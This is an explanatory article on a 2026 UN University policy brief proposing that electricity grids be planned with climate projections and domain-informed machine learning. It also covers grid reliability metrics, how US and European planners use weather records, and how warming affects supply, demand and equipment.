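# The UN University Proposal to Plan Electricity Grids with Domain-Informed AI

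## What the UN University scientists proposed

In September 2026, three scientists at the United Nations University, the academic arm of the UN, proposed that countries plan their electricity grids using estimates of future weather as well as records of past weather. Planners now size power plants and lines mostly from past records. The scientists want planners to produce the estimates partly with machine learning, under rules on how much energy the software may use and how open its workings must be.

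The proposal is a four-page policy brief, United Nations University's *Employing Domain-Informed AI for Energy Planning and Decarbonization under Uncertainty* (2026), from the university's Institute for Water, Environment and Health in Richmond Hill, Ontario. Its lead author, Renee Obringer, is a research fellow at the institute and an assistant professor of energy and mineral engineering at Pennsylvania State University. Her co-authors are Mir Matin, who heads the institute's research and training and works on using satellite and map data to manage risk, and Kaveh Madani, who directs the institute and is a research professor at the City University of New York. The university announced the brief, dated September 2026, on 4 September with a press release, United Nations University's *Electrical Grids Planned on Outdated Climate Data Face Physical and Fiscal Risk* (2026). According to a disclaimer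 on the brief's last page, the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the university's policy.

The scientists wrote for national regulators and for climate-finance institutions, such as the development banks and funds that lend for low-carbon projects. Both groups can attach conditions before money is spent, because a regulator can refuse a utility's building plan and a lender can refuse the loan. The scientists count on that power. Two of their five recommendations begin with "mandate", and another calls for an "enforceable standard".

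### Grids, planners and the two kinds of model

A grid joins power stations to customers through lines and transformers. The wires themselves store almost nothing, so at every moment the two sides of this sum have to match:

generation + discharge from storage + imports = demand + charging of storage + exports + losses

When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators give up some of their energy of motion and slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. Operators respond within seconds by drawing on reserves, which are batteries or power plants kept running below full output. If the reserves run out, automatic switches disconnect some customers to save the rest of the system. Too much supply is also a problem. When the grid cannot take all the power, wind and solar farms produce less than they could, which is called curtailment.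 The International Energy Agency reports in *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* that curtailment is rising in China, Germany, Brazil and several other markets.

Weather affects both the demand for electricity and its supply. People use more air conditioning on hot afternoons, and wind farms stop generating on still evenings. Gas plant operators can usually burn more fuel in response, but a wind farm's output depends on the wind.

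Planners work on a longer timescale than operators. A utility, grid company or ministry typically looks ten to twenty years ahead, projects demand, and decides which plants, storage and lines to build, which to retire and how much spare capacity to hold. They have to start early, since a major transmission line can take a decade to go from proposal to operation. The UN University scientists give the lifespan of this infrastructure as 15 to 20 years, without citing a source. That is about right for a large battery and similar to the length of many utility plans, but it is short for much of the grid. Transformers and high-voltage lines commonly last forty years or more, and dams even longer. These longer lifespans strengthen the scientists' case, because equipment that lasts longer will be exposed to more climate change.

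A climate model is a physics-based simulation of the atmosphere, ocean and land under a given path of emissions. (The UN University scientists use the older name, general circulation model.) It divides the globe into boxes, often about 100 kilometres across, and calculates how air, water and heat move between neighbouring boxes in short time steps, over a century or so. Clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, which is one reason the models disagree. The result is a plausible run of weather that can be used to estimate, for example, how many days a year pass 40°C, but not to predict the weather on a particular date decades ahead. A planner who needs hourly wind speeds at one hilltop gets an average over an area about the size of Lebanon. Turning that average into local detail is called downscaling, and much of the proposal depends on it.

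A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, and training is the search for good values of them. To predict electricity demand from weather, an engineer collects *n* past hours, each with its weather *x* and its recorded demand *y*, and has a computer look for the parameters *θ* that make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\bigr)^2$$

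The engineer then tests the formula on hours that played no part in the search.

The proposal needs both a climate model and a machine-learning model, as an invented example shows. Suppose a machine-learning model trained on past summers yields the rule that each degree above 20°C adds 300 megawatts of demand, and the hottest day on record reached 38°C. A climate model projects a 41°C day within the life of the next power plant, so the planner adds 900 megawatts to the expected peak. All the information about the future came from the climate model. The demand rule came from past records, which include no day at 41°C, and it might stop holding if, for example, every air conditioner in the region is already running at full power by 39°C. Planners who use domain-informed AI therefore still depend on historical data, because they have to assume that the relation between weather and demand will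 last even when they no longer assume that the weather will stay the same.

### The argument in six premises

Obringer and colleagues do not number their premises, but the case comes apart fairly cleanly into these:

1. Long-term plans for the grid generally rest on past weather, including the plans for the spikes in demand that decide how much capacity a region needs.
2. The climate is changing, so patterns in those records are unlikely to hold over the coming decades. The assumption that they will hold is called stationarity.
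3. Renewable supply and electricity demand both depend on weather. Climate change alters what sun, wind and water can produce, while heat and drought mean more air conditioning and more pumping of groundwater.
4. Money that planners commit on wrong assumptions is lost. It leaves behind stranded assets, investments that lose their value before the end of their planned life.
5. Domain-informed AI, the authors' term for transparent machine-learning models built around expert knowledge of the system, can supply better estimates of future extremes and energy needs, and supply them quickly.
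6. These models need rules, because data centres strain the same grid, and because operators and the public will not act on results that they cannot follow or that a bias in the training has skewed.

The scientists join the second and third premises into what they call a feedback loop, in which renewables, the main means of slowing climate change, become less reliable as the climate changes. This is a loop only if less reliable renewables lead to more burning of fossil fuel. That is plausible where gas plants fill the gaps, and less so where storage or imports do.

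Premises 1 to 4 support using forward-looking data, whoever produces it and by whatever method. A regulator who accepted all four could fund better downscaling of ordinary climate models without adopting AI. The case for AI in particular depends on premise 5. The scientists support it by arguing that climate projections have stayed out of energy planning because the physics-based models are inflexible and coarse and lack many of the variables that energy modellers want. If they are right about the cause, a fast and well-tailored model is a sensible remedy.

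The UN University scientists' own recommendations suggest that slow models are only part of the problem. In one, they note that uncertainty about climate, population and the economy deters investors from projects with large upfront costs. In another, they say that energy modellers and climate scientists still need to work out together which outputs planners need, and at what scale. A faster model would help with the first problem only if its estimates were also more certain, and it would not solve the second.

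### The five recommendations

1. Regulators should adopt adaptation pathways, plans made of small steps with regular reviews, so that policy can change as the climate, the economy, technology and the models themselves change.
2. Energy modellers should work closely with climate scientists, and regulators should require plans that model electricity together with the systems it depends on, such as water, transport and communications.
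3. Infrastructure managers should build AI climate emulators, fast models that imitate the output of a climate model, into official capacity planning, and the use of domain-informed AI should become an enforceable standard for approving long-term grid plans.
4. Regulators should insist on models that people can interpret, classify opaque deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) as a severe operational hazard, and require safeguards against bias from training.
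5. Agencies that use AI for grid resilience should enforce strict limits on its energy consumption, and policymakers should require the supporting data centres to run primarily on verifiable renewable energy.

A country could carry out the first two without training a model, which may make them the easiest to defend. The third is the most demanding. Elsewhere the brief describes domain-informed AI as a "complement to existing tools" and "one of many necessary solutions", but an enforceable standard would require a plan to include it before the plan could pass.

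The UN University scientists present the package as support for decarbonisation targets through 2030. But a planning standard that a regulator adopted in 2027 would govern decisions about plants and lines that mostly start operating after 2030, so any benefit would come mainly in the two or three decades after the targets fall due.

### What kind of document this is

The brief is a synthesis, with no new experiment or dataset and no worked case of a real grid planned both ways. Four of its ten references have at least one of the brief's three authors as a co-author. That isn't improper, but it matters for the claim that domain-informed models "already deliver highly accurate short- and long-term renewable forecasts". The brief supports this claim with two papers, both co-written by Obringer. Adul, Kumar and Obringer (2025) covers renewable generation in several US states, and Vitti, Marchant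 and Obringer (2026) covers solar power in Puerto Rico. The brief gives no error rate and no comparison with another method, yet its call for an enforceable standard describes the capability as "proven".

Several other claims have no references, including that planning on historical data leads to stranded assets and that demand from data centres and electric vehicles is already growing faster than the expected need for new capacity. The fifth recommendation, on the energy use of AI, has no references either. These claims may well be right, but a regulator who wanted to act on them would need to look for the evidence elsewhere.

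The university's press release makes slightly stronger claims than the brief. Its headline calls domain-informed AI "the Fix", although the release later repeats that it is one of many solutions. The brief says that rejecting these tools "might lead to delayed decarbonization", while Madani says in the release that rejecting them "would slow decarbonisation". The proposal is better judged by the more cautious wording in the brief.

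### Will renewables nearly triple by 2030?

The UN University scientists write that the renewable energy sector should "nearly triple in size by 2030", citing the IEA's *Renewables 2024*. This is a fair paraphrase of that report. According to Outlook Business' *Renewables to Power Nearly Half of Global Electricity by 2030*, the agency then expected capacity to reach 2.7 times its 2022 level, with more than 5,500 gigawatts added by the end of the decade.

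The brief gives no baseline for "nearly triple." A reader in September 2026 will probably count from 2026, but the agency was counting from 2022. In the agency's 2025 forecast, which was already available when the brief came out, capacity only about doubles from 2025 to 2030, an increase of 4,600 gigawatts. That forecast also lowered the projection for 2030 to 2.6 times the 2022 level, and IEA's *Renewable electricity* puts total capacity that year at 9,530 gigawatts.

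The newest edition appeared on 6 November 2026, as RTP's *Capacidade das energias renováveis até 2030 ficará aquém do acordado na COP28* (2026) reported, two months too late for the scientists to use. EconoTimes' *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* (2026) gives the main forecast as 9,710 gigawatts in 2030, again about 2.6 times the 2022 level. At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, nearly 200 countries set a goal of tripling capacity by 2030. That would take roughly 11,200 gigawatts on those figures, some 1,500 more than forecast. The agency now expects the tripling around 2032, or in 2031 in a more favourable case. Solar panels make up three-quarters of the forecast growth to 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026).

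"Nearly triple" is therefore somewhat out of date and easy to misread, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Premise 3 requires only that a growing share of electricity depend on the weather. Capacity is the wrong measure of that share because it counts what a solar panel could produce at its best, and a panel produces nothing at night. Generation is a better measure, and the IEA forecast in 2025 that wind, solar and other variable renewables would generate almost 30% of the world's electricity by 2030, double their share at the time.

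The reasons for the 2025 revision also matter for the proposal, because they were policy changes that a planner could not have foreseen even with a perfect climate projection. The agency cut its growth forecast for the United States by almost half in a single year because of an earlier end to federal tax credits, new import restrictions and limits on permits for wind and solar projects. For China, it pointed to a switch from fixed tariffs to auctions.

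## How past weather is built into grid plans

The UN University proposal's first premise is that long-term grid plans are "generally" based on past weather. Weather records enter a plan at five points, and planners who want to use projections instead have to replace the records at each one.

### The demand forecast

Planners start with a formula for demand fitted to data from past hours. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., fits hourly models for each zone of its network. Power Magazine lists their inputs as weather, calendar events, economic data and how customers use electricity. Temperature alone would not be enough. In Poland, demand is higher in January than in May even at the same temperature, partly because people need more lighting on short days, according to the *European Resource Adequacy Assessment* (2025), a yearly study by ENTSO-E, the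 association of Europe's transmission operators.

Planners then have to give the formula weather for a year that has not happened yet. They usually combine the economy expected in, say, 2030 with the weather of each past year in turn, which gives a range of possible peaks. Demand has an even chance of exceeding the middle of that range, called the 50/50 forecast, and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the 90/10 forecast. ReliabilityFirst's *Summer Reliability Assessment* compares PJM's supply with both forecasts.

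PJM (2025) shifts each year in its weather record forwards and backwards by up to six days, which turns one year into 13 scenarios. A heatwave that fell on a weekend in 1995 then also appears on working days, when offices and factories add to demand. The shifts create new combinations of weather and calendar but no new weather, so the hottest hour in the scenarios is still the hottest hour in the record.

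### Weather years and the one-day-in-ten-years standard

A weather year is one year of hourly weather, real or simulated, that planners use to test a power system. They use it mainly in resource adequacy studies, which examine whether a system has enough generation, storage and imports to meet demand in all but a small, set number of hours. Whole years are better than separate lists of temperatures and wind speeds because they keep the conditions that occur together. On a still, freezing evening, for example, heating demand is high while wind output is low, and planners would miss that combination if they sampled temperature and wind speed separately.

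For each weather year, a computer calculates hourly demand and the output of wind, solar and hydro power. It then picks random breakdowns of power stations and lines, simulates running the system hour by hour at the lowest cost, and counts the hours when supply falls short. Planners repeat this with new breakdowns until the average stops changing much. ENTSO-E combined 36 weather years with 15 sets of breakdowns, which made 540 runs for each future year it examined.

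The average is the loss-of-load expectation, or LOLE:

$$\text{LOLE}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\text{LLD}_j$$

Here *J* is the number of runs and LLD*ⱼ* is the number of hours in run *j* when resources do not cover demand. If 54 of the 540 runs had a four-hour shortfall and the rest had none, LOLE would be 0.4 hours a year. LOLE does not measure the size of a shortfall, so planners also calculate expected unserved energy, in megawatt-hours a year. E3 (2025), a consultancy that evaluated PJM's model, lists both measures among the standard outputs.

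American planners usually count days with a shortfall instead of hours. Their standard is one such day in ten years, a LOLE of 0.1 days a year. A day with one hour of shortfall counts as much as a day with ten. Some people read the standard as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which is much looser because most shortfalls last only a few hours.

PJM's study for the year starting in June 2028 uses weather from June 1993 to May 2025, according to its *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* (2026). That is 32 weather years, or nearly 11,700 days. Over a period that long, the standard allows an expected 3.2 days of shortfall. Nearly all the days are harmless, and a few spells of extreme weather largely determine how much capacity the region needs. If those spells become more or less likely, that amount changes, even if ordinary days stay much the same.

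### The reserve margin and the credit for wind and solar

The reserve margin is the capacity a system needs beyond its forecast peak demand, as a share of that peak. To find it, planners raise or lower demand in the model until LOLE reaches the target, then compare installed capacity with the demand it can serve. PJM (2025) calculated a margin of 20.0% for the year starting in June 2027. With a forecast peak of 164,186 megawatts, the region needed 197,023 megawatts of capacity, and PJM counted 198,379, a surplus of 1,356. If the forecast peak had been 1% higher, the requirement would have risen by more than that surplus.

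A megawatt of solar panels does less for reliability than a megawatt of nuclear power, and planners express the difference as a capacity credit. In the textbook method, they add 1,000 megawatts of solar to the model, which lowers LOLE, and then gradually remove capacity from an imaginary plant that never fails until LOLE returns to its original level. If they can remove 80 megawatts, solar gets a credit of 8%.

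That is PJM's actual figure for panels that follow the sun. Its other credits for the same year include 95% for nuclear plants, 74% for combined-cycle gas plants, 58% for four-hour batteries and 41% for onshore wind. Solar does badly because most of the risk in PJM's model falls in winter, when demand often peaks in the dark. The weather record therefore influences which season looks riskiest, and so which technologies earn money in PJM's capacity auctions. If winters become milder, a plan based on the old record could overpay for protection against cold and undervalue solar, leading planners to build the wrong things as well as too little.

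PJM's record of power plant performance begins in June 2012, later than its weather record. For a cold day in 1994, the model uses plant performance from later days in the same temperature band. A day hotter than any since 2012 would have no close match.

### Design temperatures of lines and transformers

Weather records also influence the equipment itself. Current heats a power line, and the hot metal expands and sags towards the ground, so engineers set a maximum temperature for the wire. The largest current it can carry follows from a balance of heat:

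$$I_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{q_c+q_r-q_s}{R}}$$

For each metre of line, *q_c* is the heat that moving air carries away, *q_r* is the heat the wire radiates, *q_s* is the heat it absorbs from the sun, and *R* is the wire's electrical resistance. Both kinds of cooling weaken as the air approaches the wire's temperature, so a line can carry less current on hot days, when customers want more electricity.

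Engineers have traditionally picked one cautious set of conditions, such as air at 40 °C, full sun and a breeze of 0.6 metres a second, and treated the current a power line can safely carry in those conditions as a fixed limit. The usual American standard for transformers is based on air that never exceeds 40 °C and averages no more than 30 °C over any 24 hours. In hotter air, the insulation ages faster unless operators reduce the load.

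Planners redo a demand forecast every year or two, but a design temperature stays with the equipment. Dubus, Troccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Climate Services to Build Climate Resilient Power Systems*, put the life of high-voltage overhead lines at up to 80 to 100 years. Operators can reduce the consequences of a poor choice by recalculating a line's limit from the actual air temperature, and US federal regulators have ordered transmission owners to do so. A line with too low a design temperature then loses some capacity on the hottest days but remains usable.

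### What one degree does to a one-in-ten-year day

Suppose that the hottest day of the year in some city averages 36 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C from year to year. If these yearly maximums follow a normal distribution, the value that they exceed in one year out of ten is

$$36+1.28\times1.5\approx37.9\ \text{°C}$$

If the average rises by 1 °C and the spread stays the same, the old threshold is only 0.9 °C above the new average, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The chance of passing it in a given year is then 27%. Temperatures would exceed a design limit of 37.9 °C in five of 20 years instead of two.

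Warming proportionally increases the chance of passing rarer thresholds more. The one-in-a-hundred-year value in the same city is 39.5 °C, and after one degree of warming the year's hottest day passes it about once in 21 years. The figures depend on the curve used. With a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians often prefer for yearly maximums because it allows for more very high values, the one-in-ten-year value is passed in 22% of years after the warming.

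The example also shows why the age of a weather record matters. The midpoint of PJM's weather data is June 2009, more than 19 years before the midpoint of its study period. The world's land has warmed by roughly 0.3 °C a decade since the 1980s. If PJM's hottest days warmed at that rate, those in the record would be about 0.6 °C too cool for the study period. In the invented city, that difference would be enough to turn a one-in-ten-year day into a one-in-five-year day.

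### The stationarity debate

Hydrologists argued about this problem before most electricity planners did, because dams and flood walls also last for generations. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly and colleagues rejected stationarity, the assumption that rivers fluctuate within fixed limits that engineers can learn from old measurements. They argued that climate change was altering the averages and extremes of rainfall and river flow, so water planners should no longer assume stationarity by default and should use climate models to estimate how the probabilities would change.

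Serinaldi and Kilsby replied in *Stationarity Is Undead* (2015) that a model with a trend has more numbers to estimate from the same short record, and that the extra uncertainty can outweigh the gain in realism. They did not deny that the climate was changing. Luke and colleagues tested the point in *Predicting Nonstationary Flood Frequencies* (2017) by fitting models to the first half of each of 1,250 American records of yearly peak river flow and predicting the second half. The models without a trend did better overall, and extending a fitted trend into the future was rarely the best choice. Where people had physically changed the river basin, however, the best method was to fit a trend to the first half and hold its final value constant.

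A little algebra shows when the critics are right. Let *b* be the true trend per year, SE its standard error when a planner estimates it from *n* years of data, *σ* the spread from year to year, and *d* the number of years from the middle of the record to the year of interest. If the trend is a straight line and the years are independent, the expected squared errors in predicting the average are:

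$$\text{long-run average: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}+b^2d^2\qquad\qquad \text{fitted trend: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\text{SE}^2d^2$$

A fitted trend predicts better than a plain average only if the true trend is larger than the standard error of its estimate. In the invented city, which warms by 0.3 °C a decade, 40 years of data give a standard error of about 0.2 °C a decade, so the fitted trend predicts better. With 20 years of data, the standard error is almost 0.6 °C a decade, so the plain average predicts better, even though it is biased.

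River floods vary so much from year to year that a trend in them is hard to measure. Temperature varies much less, so the case for abandoning stationarity is stronger for heat-driven demand than for hydropower. When the record is too short to show a trend, a climate model helps because it derives the trend from physics and expected emissions. But the model has its own errors, and a planner who replaces the record with a projection accepts those errors instead of the record's.

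### Practice in the United States

The claim by the United Nations University scientists is well supported in the United States. The clearest evidence is TPL-008-1, the first national standard for how transmission planners prepare for extreme heat and cold. NERC, which writes the country's mandatory reliability standards, sets out the rules in *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*. At least once every five years, the planners in each zone must study how their future network would perform in one shared heat event and one shared cold event. They must choose each event from the 20 most extreme by three-day average temperature, using at least 40 years of data that end no more than five years before the choice. If the network cannot stay within its limits, either with everything working or after losing a single generator, line or transformer, the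 planners must write a plan to correct the problem.

The benchmark events that NERC supplies come entirely from the past. Its *ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024) describes how staff chose them from simulated weather for 1980 to 2022, with station records for Canada. Staff gave no extra weight to recent years and left out the American dataset's hourly projections up to 2099.

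| Region | Heat event | Cold event |
|---|---|---|
| West | July 2006 | December 1990 to January 1991 |
| Central and Southeast | June to July 2012 | December 1989 |
| Northeast | July 2021 | January 1994 |

All three cold events are more than 30 years old, and all three heat events date from 2006 or later. This is expected in a warming climate, although six events are too few to prove anything. NERC's choice for the Pacific Northwest is odd, because it recommended the heatwave of July 2006 even though the record included the more severe heat dome of June 2021, when Portland, Oregon, reached 46.7 °C. NERC looked for heat that struck several zones at once, which may explain the choice. NERC's *TPL-008-1 Benchmark Temperature Events* (2025) gives data on the 40 hottest and coldest spells, and NERC invites planners who disagree with its choice to develop a common event of their own.

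ScottMadden's *FERC Homes In on Transmission* recounts that when FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered the standard in 2023, it had already found that planners could not simply project historical weather forward. But the order let NERC use past events, projections or both, and NERC used past events. FERC (2025) approved the result that February, agreed that projections could make planning more accurate, and said it expected NERC to add them to the library. NERC plans to develop new events in the third year of its five-year cycle, around 2027. The obligations on planners phase in over five years.

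Better methods are available. *Resource Adequacy*, guidance from the American electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, describes three grades of weather data. The most basic is 15 years from a nearby station, the middle grade is 30 years, and the best is 500 simulated years adjusted for climate, including rare possibilities such as a decade-long drought. Judged only by length, PJM's 32 years are close to the middle grade.

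For its 2021 plan, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for the hydropower-heavy Pacific Northwest, replaced observed temperatures from 1948 to 2017 with projected ones for 2020 to 2050 (Northwest Power and Conservation Council, 2020). It used three climate scenarios that roughly covered the range of the 19 available. The projections gave only daily temperatures, so staff estimated hourly temperatures using the daily pattern from a single past year, according to the council's *Integrating Climate Change Policies and Data*.

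The California Energy Commission uses projected temperatures in its demand forecast, after adjusting them to match the levels and patterns at local weather stations. Its staff report that errors remain at some stations and in the hourly patterns, and they have not yet developed a method for weather variables other than temperature. They also remove the warming trend from past temperatures, so that earlier years can represent the climate of a later one. *Resource Adequacy Planning*, a Canadian guide from Ouranos, treats such adjusted records as an alternative to projections. The method preserves real storms and heatwaves, but in its simplest form it assumes that every day warms by the same amount.

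California is only now getting comparable data on electricity supply. A state-funded team led by the company Eagle Rock Analytics has used climate projections to produce hourly profiles for solar and wind and weekly ones for hydropower. The team presented its final results in March 2026 to a committee that included the state's grid operator and utility regulator, according to Energize Innovation's *Climate-Informed Generation Capacity Modeling to Support a Climate Resilient Transition*.

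### Practice in Europe

For Europe as a whole, the claim is out of date. Up to version 3.0, ENTSO-E's climate database used only past weather, and version 3.1 only corrected past temperatures for the warming trend. ENTSO-E then worked with the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service to add climate projections, which it used in its 2024 and 2025 adequacy studies. Version 4.2 has 75 past weather years and 2,064 projected ones. The projected years come from six climate models, each run under four emissions scenarios for 2015 to 2100.

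The service built most of this database without machine learning. It converts projected wind and sunshine into electricity with physical formulas, which Dubus and colleagues prefer because formulas trained on past output reflect past turbines and panels. The exception is hydropower, which the database estimates with a machine-learning method called a random forest, using only temperature and rainfall as inputs. Dubus and colleagues list this among the weaknesses they want to fix, possibly with a physical model of river flow.

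National practice varies more. Dubus and colleagues, several of whom work for grid operators, report that only a few operators have adopted climate projections, and that early users such as RTE in France and Elia in Belgium relied on a single climate model. RTE's 2025 network plan used three sets of 200 simulated years, one for the present climate and two for the 2050s under different emissions scenarios. RTE's demand forecasts for the European study use projected temperatures, but RTE still uses past consumption to estimate how heating and air conditioning respond to temperature.

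The UN University scientists blame slow adoption on the difficulty of turning climate models into usable local data. Dubus and colleagues partly agree, saying that long processing chains and a lack of common standards delay the use of new projections. In Europe, computing time also limits how much planners can use the projections once they are available. ENTSO-E used 36 of the database's 2,064 projected weather years in its 2025 study because its power system model takes so long to run. It took 12 consecutive years from each of three climate models, but noted that meteorologists recommend about 30 years, and no fewer than 20, to represent natural variability. The choice of emissions scenario mattered less because the scenarios barely diverge before 2035 to 2040.

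ENTSO-E could use only three of the 36 weather years in the part of the study that estimates which power plants investors will build or close. Its planners already have over 50 times as many weather years as they can run, and a faster climate emulator would add to that surplus. They would benefit more from a faster model of the power system or a better way of choosing which years to test.

American and European planners have decades of station records, public climate services and specialist staff. Lower-income countries may well lack these, and a ministry without them is more likely to be short of usable weather data. A cheap and reliable source of local projections could make more difference there.

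## What a warmer climate does to supply, demand and equipment

Warming affects some parts of an electricity system far more than others. In most places it barely changes the average yearly output of wind and solar farms. On the hottest days, though, it raises demand while reducing how much electricity gas plants can generate and power lines can carry. *Energy systems* (Clarke, Wei and colleagues, 2022) surveys the research on these effects for the latest assessment by the IPCC, the UN body that reviews climate science.

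### Solar panels

Heat makes a solar panel less efficient. For a typical silicon panel, the output is roughly

$$P=P_{\text{rated}}\times\frac{G}{1000}\times\bigl[1-0.0035\,(T-25)\bigr]$$

where *G* is the sunlight in watts per square metre and *T* is the temperature of the panel itself in °C. In full sun a panel runs about 30 °C hotter than the air, so when the air is at 35 °C it produces 86% of its rated power. Three degrees of warming would lower that to 85%.

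Changes in cloud cover can matter more, and their direction varies by region. Clarke and colleagues report that models project that solar output will rise by less than 3% by the end of the century in southern Europe, northern and southern Africa, Central America and the Caribbean. Regional climate models show average sunlight at the ground falling over most of Europe by 0.6 watts per square metre each decade from 2006 to 2100, a total drop of roughly 4% from today's level.

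Kumler, Kravitz and colleagues expect sunlight in the mainland United States to stay within a few percent of its current level, rising in the Southeast and falling in the West (*Renewable Energy in a Climate-Changed, Solar-Radiation-Modified World*). They warn that climate models represent clouds and airborne particles poorly, which makes even the direction of change uncertain in many regions. Haze, which blocks some sunlight, has thinned over China and Europe and thickened over India, so the output of Indian solar panels depends partly on how the country regulates smoke.

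### Wind farms

The power of a wind turbine is

$$P=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho A v^3 C_p$$

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *A* is the area the blades sweep, *v* is the wind speed and *C_p* is the share of the wind's energy that the turbine captures. Because speed enters as a cube, a 2% drop in wind speed removes about 6% of the energy. Warm air is also thinner, but three degrees of warming costs only about 1%.

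Most studies find small changes in wind speed. Kumler and colleagues cite work on North America that found changes generally below 5% of the current average energy in the wind, less than normal year-to-year variation. Clarke and colleagues report rising wind resources in northern Europe and falling ones in southern Europe. If emissions are high, shifts in the jet streams could reduce wind power across the northern mid-latitudes and increase it in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere.

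One weakness of these estimates is that climate models usually give wind speeds at 10 metres above the ground, while turbine blades sweep through air between 30 and 300 metres up. Researchers estimate the speed at blade height with a formula in which speed grows as a fixed power of height. Raising the exponent from 0.14 to 0.20 increases the estimated energy at 100 metres by half. A constant error in the exponent would cancel out when calculating a percentage change, but the true exponent varies with the hour and the season. According to Kumler and colleagues, the fixed-exponent formula often exaggerates future changes.

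Long calm spells worry planners more than slightly less wind on average. Some research suggests that winds will become more uniform across Europe, so neighbouring countries would have calm spells at the same time and less electricity to sell each other. Clarke and colleagues say this could increase the need for backup energy by up to 7% by the end of the century. But they also cite work that found no significant change in periods of very low wind, and they have low confidence in any effect on backup needs.

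### Hydropower

A hydropower plant's output is proportional to the flow of water through its turbines and the height the water falls. If a river loses 10% of its flow, a plant without a reservoir loses about 10% of its generation. Warming changes how much water rivers carry and when they carry it. More winter precipitation falls as rain instead of snow, and the remaining snow melts earlier, so rivers run higher in winter and spring and lower in summer, when people use air conditioning.

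Clarke and colleagues report that the world's hydropower potential would fall 0.4% to 6.1% by the 2080s, depending on emissions. Regional changes would be much larger, with most high-latitude areas gaining 5 to 20% and areas with more drought losing as much. Glacier-fed rivers can carry extra water for some decades before their flow declines as the ice disappears.

In *An Integrated Hydroclimatic Assessment of Future Reservoir and Hydropower Operations*, Bokhari, Corsi and colleagues simulated 1,384 US dams, 326 of them with power plants, up to 2075. They fed runoff based on six climate models into a river network model with rules for how each dam stores and releases water. On average, total hydropower generation rose by 3%. Generation rose by 9% in winter and 5% in spring, but fell by 3.4% in summer. Reservoirs reduced the summer loss by storing some of the spring water.

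The researchers used only a very high emissions scenario, and the results depended heavily on the choice of climate model, especially in the West. Other choices also matter, since an earlier study by Broman and colleagues, as described by Bokhari and colleagues, used the same six climate models and projected an increase of about 10% by mid-century. The recent past is less encouraging than either projection. Since 1980, about four-fifths of US hydropower plants have produced a shrinking share of their maximum output, because of both operating constraints and a lack of water.

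### Gas, coal and nuclear plants

A gas turbine draws in a nearly fixed volume of air each second. Air at 40 °C is 8% less dense than air at 15 °C, so the turbine takes in less of it and cannot burn as much fuel. Compressing hot air also takes more work. As a rule of thumb, gas turbines lose between 0.5% and 1% of their output for each degree Celsius the air warms. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect of air temperature as relatively small for coal and nuclear plants, which boil water to drive steam turbines.

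The bigger problem for steam plants is cooling water. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant turns a third of its heat into electricity and releases the other 2,000 megawatts into river water flowing through it at 50 cubic metres a second. The water leaves about 9.6 °C warmer than it came in. If the law forbids discharges above 30 °C, the plant can run at full power until the river reaches 20.4 °C. Each further degree cuts output by about 105 megawatts, so in a 24 °C river the plant can produce only about 630 megawatts. A planner could not predict this loss from the yearly average river temperature, because it begins only when the river passes 20.4 °C.

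In the summer of 2022, the French utility EDF cut output at several reactors because of warm rivers. Clarke and colleagues report that, worldwide, thermal plants (which run on heat, including coal, gas and nuclear) ran 3.8% less on average in drought years, and that climate-related disruptions at nuclear plants have become more common. Owners can install cooling towers or air cooling, which need less river water, but air cooling lowers efficiency and works worst on hot days. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide could raise a coal plant's water use by up to 50%.

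### Lines, transformers and storms

The heat balance that limits the current in a power line also shows how much capacity the line loses in hot weather. Both kinds of cooling are roughly proportional to the gap between the temperature of the wire and that of the air. Leaving out sunshine, the highest safe current therefore varies as

$$I_{\max}\propto\sqrt{T_{\text{wire}}-T_{\text{air}}}$$

When the air warms from 35 to 40 °C, a line that can safely run at up to 75 °C loses 6.5% of its capacity, while one that can run at up to 100 °C loses about 4%. Old lines with low limits therefore lose the most. Transformers also shed heat more slowly in hot, still air, and Clarke and colleagues note that failures are more likely in cities because they are warmer.

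The evidence on other hazards is uneven. Clarke and colleagues expect more frequent wildfires, which often occur in the dry, windy conditions that make them hardest to fight. Rising seas and storm surges threaten coastal substations. Tropical cyclones are likely to bring heavier rain, but there is limited evidence that extreme winds will become stronger or more common. Snow and ice, whose weight can bring down lines, should become less of a problem overall, although severe cold spells will still occur. A general margin for worse weather would therefore overprotect some equipment against ice and underprotect other equipment against fire and floods.

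### Demand for electricity

Warming increases the use of air conditioning and reduces the need for heating. The net effect depends on where people live and how they heat their homes. According to research that Clarke and colleagues cite, the saving on heating in European homes should outweigh the extra cooling, while the reverse is true in China. One study they describe estimates that climate change will raise worldwide energy use 7 to 17% by 2050. Another projects that US electricity consumption at the end of the century would be 20% higher in summer and 6% lower in winter.

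Peak electricity demand can grow faster than total demand. By mid-century, peak summer demand per person in the United States could rise by 4.2 to 15%, though efficient air conditioners would reduce that increase. Savings from milder winters are uncertain because homes that switch from gas boilers to electric heat pumps make electricity demand more sensitive to cold.

The UN University scientists also mention groundwater pumping but give no figure for it. The electricity a pump needs is proportional to the amount of water multiplied by the height it is lifted. If farmers pump 20% more water in a dry year, and the water table has dropped from 50 to 60 metres below ground, they use 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as much electricity. The same drought may also have reduced the region's hydropower.

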